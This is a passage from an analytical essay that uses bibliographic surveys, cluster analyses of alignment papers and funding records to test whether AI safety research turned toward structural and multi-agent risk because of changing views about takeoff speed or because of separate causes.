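The field's growth makes the takeoff explanation harder to test, because growth alone would have produced more papers on almost any topic. Suppose a field publishes 20 papers a year and 5% of them, or one paper, are structural. If the field grows to 400 papers a year and the share stays at 5%, there will be 20 structural papers a year even though nobody has changed their priorities. If the takeoff explanation is right, the share should rise as well as the number, so a useful count would need to measure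 structural papers as a share of all the field's papers each year.

### A bibliography with two categories

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) collects research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Riedel and Deibel tried to find every formal work that 17 organisations with an interest in safety had produced since 2016, and found about 360. Formal works included journal articles, conference papers, books, manuscripts and institutes' own reports. The database also contains about 570 other items, such as blog posts and older papers, but Riedel and Deibel mostly left these out of their analysis because the coverage was too patchy.

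They divided research into *technical safety*, which concerns the design and understanding of AI systems, and *meta safety*, which includes forecasting, governance, policy and strategy. Structural work can belong to either. Dafoe's research agenda fits under meta safety, while a paper on how several AI systems bargain with each other would probably count as technical safety. Meta safety also includes forecasts of takeoff, so growth in that category might reflect more arguments about takeoff, more work on structural risk, or more of something else.

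The most surprising result was a fall in technical work in 2020:

| Technical safety works | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal works from the safety organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Formal works from all organisations | 92 | 82 |
| With blog posts included | 125 | 161 |

Riedel and Deibel found no such fall in meta safety. Whether this shows a move from technical problems towards governance depends heavily on what one counts. The safety organisations' formal output fell by 32%, but output from all organisations fell by only 11%, and the total rose once blog posts were included. Shares can also mislead, since meta safety's share would have risen from 41% to 50% even if the safety organisations had produced a constant 50 meta safety papers a year.

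Riedel and Deibel considered several explanations for the fall in technical papers. The pandemic might have disrupted research, and most of the fall was in conference papers, but the number of conference papers on meta safety increased. Recent papers are harder to find, but that should affect both technical and meta safety papers. MIRI had stopped publishing its research by default, but output also fell at much larger producers of technical papers, including DeepMind and OpenAI. Riedel and Deibel concluded that they did not understand the fall and warned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data.

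Their rule for including papers matters more here than the odd result for 2020. They left out any work that its authors would probably have written even without concern about transformative AI. This makes sense for a database meant partly for donors, who want to know what their money adds, but it removes much of the evidence for the independent-growth account. A political scientist's paper on AI and nuclear deterrence, or a machine-learning paper on cooperation between programs, might be directly relevant to structural risk and still not qualify. The main analysis also excludes blog posts, so it omits both Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds and his later stories of failure.

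A reviewer who writes under the name Larks published a yearly survey of the field from 2016 to 2021 to help donors compare organisations. The survey for 2017, *2017 AI risk literature review and charity*, gives more attention to published articles than to blog posts. Larks also tried to judge whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written a paper anyway, a test much like Riedel and Deibel's. The reviews go through the field one organisation at a time, so a count of structural papers taken from them would depend on which organisations Larks covered and which papers seemed worth a donor's attention. It would also depend on how the counter defined "structural".

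### Five clusters, none of them structural

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm to find the categories instead of choosing them in advance. They took 2,138 posts from the AI Alignment Forum and 707 papers from a server where scientists post work before peer review. A language model converted each text's title and abstract, or opening paragraphs for the many forum posts without an abstract, into 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects received similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorted the texts into five clusters. The researchers named the clusters by looking at who had written most in each one and skimming the articles.

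| Cluster | Articles | Share of all clusters | Most prolific author | Five most prolific authors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 31% | Stuart Armstrong (154) | up to 45% |
| Value alignment | 670 | 21% | Stuart Armstrong (54) | up to 25% |
| Tool alignment (mostly language models) | 593 | 19% | Jacob Steinhardt (20) | up to 13% |
| Agent alignment | 567 | 18% | Sergey Levine (55) | up to 29% |
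| AI governance | 383 | 12% | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) | up to 18% |

The percentages are calculated from the paper's figures. The last column gives upper limits because two of the leading authors may have written an article together. The shares are approximate because the clusters contain 3,201 articles in total, although the two sources supplied only 2,845.

Governance was the smallest cluster, and it is a poor measure of structural work. Its most prolific author was Kokotajlo, who wrote a lot about takeoff and forecasting in these years. Dafoe came second with 19 articles. The cluster therefore probably includes both the supposed cause, writing on takeoff, and the supposed effect, structural work, much like Riedel and Deibel's category of meta safety. Technical work on groups of AI systems would mostly have ended up in other clusters.

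The choice of sources also makes governance research look smaller than it was. Political scientists often publish in policy magazines or through their own institutes, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe did on Lawfare. Kirchner and colleagues thought a strong bias was unlikely, because people often repost or announce reports and blog posts on the forum. Alignment researchers probably do this more than people who write mainly for governments.

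They found that output on the two platforms grew from fewer than 20 articles in 2017 to more than 400 a year by 2022. Some of that growth came from having a new place to publish, as the forum only opened in 2018. Still, the growth was large enough to explain a big increase in structural papers even if nobody had changed their mind about takeoff.

The apparent sharp drop after 2019 in their count of papers on the preprint server turned out to be false. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (2022), their forum post about the project, explains that they had started from Riedel and Deibel's database and had been cautious about adding newer papers. They then trained a program to recognise alignment research and ran it on the server's whole AI section. It selected 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as were on the original list, and the new count rose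 steeply after 2019.

The new total is not necessarily more accurate. Given one alignment paper and one paper that alignment researchers had only cited, the program would score the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. It was also trained on the older, hand-picked list, so it may have missed work on newer subjects. Still, if a change of method can reverse a trend in the counts, the counts could easily miss a modest shift towards structural risk.

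The lists of authors are more informative than the totals. Christiano was among the five most prolific authors on value alignment, with 29 articles, and on tool alignment, with 13. He wasn't among the top five in governance, where nine articles were enough for fifth place. Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2013 model of an AI race, wrote at least 239 articles, nine of them in the governance cluster. So the best-known defender of gradual takeoff and one of the earliest modelers of competition both wrote mainly about other things, while Dafoe and others produced the governance work. This fits independent growth better than the idea that people changed their view of takeoff and then their topic. But the table combines all years up to March 2022, so some less prolific authors may have made that change.

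### Political scientists and rival governments

The other possible causes began at different times, and only some of them could have affected both views of takeoff and structural work:

| Possible cause | Important from | Belief in gradual takeoff | Structural work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political scientists join the field | 2017–2018 | little effect | yes, in governance |
| National AI strategies and US–China rivalry | 2016–2017 | unclear | yes, mainly in governance |
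| Deep learning's commercial progress | about 2012 | yes | yes |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | about 2017 | little effect | yes, in technical research |
| New funding | 2016 | yes | yes |

Dafoe had drafted his research agenda by July 2017, and his governance programme at the Future of Humanity Institute published it in August 2018. In 2019 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, began advising the American government on similar questions. Dafoe's programme left Oxford University in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. These institutions paid political scientists to study AI, and many of those political scientists already studied how states can end up in wars and arms races that none of them wanted. They could apply the same ideas to AI without a theory of takeoff.

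The Lawfare article itself is the best documentary evidence for this cause. In it, Zwetsloot and Dafoe were responding to AI policy initiatives that already had reducing risk as one of their aims. That is good evidence of why they wrote the article, but weaker evidence of why their institute existed or why anyone funded it.

Growth in AI governance research does not always mean more work on structural risk. In 2021, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI studied the failed negotiations over international control of nuclear weapons in the 1940s, which is clearly relevant to competition between states. But they also wrote about where leading AI researchers want to live and how machine-learning researchers view ethical questions. Anyone who measured interest in structural risk by counting governance papers would include all of these.

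Governments had become interested in AI before the two essays of February 2018. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the Obama administration was trying to understand AI safety in 2016. Canada announced a national AI strategy in March 2017, and in July China published a plan to become the world's leading AI power by 2030. Dafoe's first draft dates from the same month, so China's plan probably did not prompt it, but rivalry between the United States and China would have made his questions seem more urgent to readers and funders.

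This rivalry's effect on views of takeoff is less clear. Competition between two large countries with similar technology makes it easier to imagine several powerful actors, but a race between states also fits the older picture of a local takeoff. National strategies could therefore have increased structural work while making people more worried about a single winner. They also can't explain all of the structural work, because the first race model appeared four years before China's plan.

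### Visible progress, and programs that learn together

Deep learning is the most plausible common cause. By 2017 companies were using it to recognise speech, translate text and sort photographs, although none of their systems came close to general intelligence. This made it easier to believe Christiano's claim that useful but limited AI would come first. Because several companies could build such systems, it was also easier to picture a world of many competing developers. Drexler's report is the clearest example of this reasoning.

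The same progress could support the opposite view. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that became superhuman at the board game Go within days by playing against itself. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson, because the program had improved so quickly and with so little human help. Hanson had defended gradual change in 2008 and Christiano in 2014, so later progress cannot explain where their views came from, though it may explain why more readers found those views persuasive around 2018.

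Multi-agent reinforcement learning had a narrower effect. In February 2017 DeepMind researchers trained two programs to gather apples in a simple game where each could temporarily knock the other out. The programs did so more often when apples were scarce. Experiments like this gave computer scientists a way to study conflict and cooperation directly, and the method works the same way whether takeoff is gradual or sudden. A researcher who started with a question about learning could end up with results relevant to structural risk.

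Few researchers made that last connection on their own. As Critch complained in 2021, most people in this field were not thinking about human extinction. One of the most important links came from governance, when Dafoe and several DeepMind researchers proposed a research programme on cooperative AI in December 2020. Dafoe moved to DeepMind the following year, and by 2022 Kirchner and colleagues were citing a shorter version of the proposal among their examples of alignment research. A political scientist had therefore helped bring an idea about institutions and cooperation into technical work, a more direct route than any change of mind about takeoff.

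### Who paid, and when

Open Philanthropy made AI safety one of its main areas in 2016 and soon began to give much more, according to Timelines Wiki. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Critch later worked, launched the same year. Both events came before the essays of 2018 and most of the structural work that followed. Open Philanthropy supported AI Impacts, which published Grace's case against a sudden jump, and later supported CSET. Money from one source could therefore have helped both lines of work grow at about the same time, without either influencing the other.

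In 2021 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, gave about $47 million to CSET and about $12 million to CHAI. These grants suggest that by then it found governance at least as attractive as technical research. They don't show how much it valued work on structural risk, because CSET also studied immigration, military technology and the Chinese AI industry, and CHAI mostly studied how one system can learn what people want.

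Other funding arrived too late to explain the early work. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation involving AI systems, dates from 2021. By then Dafoe and his colleagues had published their proposal, and Critch had ranked research areas and begun to write about failures among many systems. The foundation is better seen as a result of that interest. It then helped to sustain the subject, and it published the 2025 report on multi-agent risks that Lewis Hammond led. Krueger's research group at Cambridge received about $1 million from another fund in 2021, a year after his agenda with Critch.

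Grants might record changing priorities better than publications do. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) suggests that funding and staff numbers may be a reasonable way to compare research agendas when some belong to large laboratories and others to a few individuals. It also warns that its categories overlap substantially. A list of grants by topic from 2016 to 2021, with each funder's stated reasons, would come closer to testing the takeoff explanation. If funders began supporting structural work because they no longer expected a single winner, some would presumably have written that down.

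### Governance changed before technical research

Governance researchers produced their main early work on structural risk between 2017 and 2019, while comparable technical programmes date mostly from 2020 and 2021. Separate causes explain this delay more easily than a single change in the field's view of takeoff. Political scientists could apply existing theories of war and bargaining as soon as someone hired them to study AI. Technical researchers had to turn similar concerns into problems they could define mathematically or test in experiments, and few people with the right skills were worried about catastrophe.

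Technical researchers may also have moved towards structural questions less than the new programmes suggest. Critch scored, out of 10, how neglected ten technical areas were in 2015 and in 2020. By his scores, nearly all of technical safety research became less neglected. As a rough comparison, neglect fell by an average of 2 points in the four areas closest to structural risk, which involve several people or several AI systems, and by 1.8 points in the other six.

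These marks are one researcher's subjective impressions. Fairness alone accounts for half of the total fall in the first group, because its mark for neglect dropped from 7 to 3. Fairness research grew largely because people worried about discrimination by systems already in use, such as those that help decide who gets a loan. Without fairness, neglect in that group fell by an average of only 1.3 points, less than in the areas that involve a single system.
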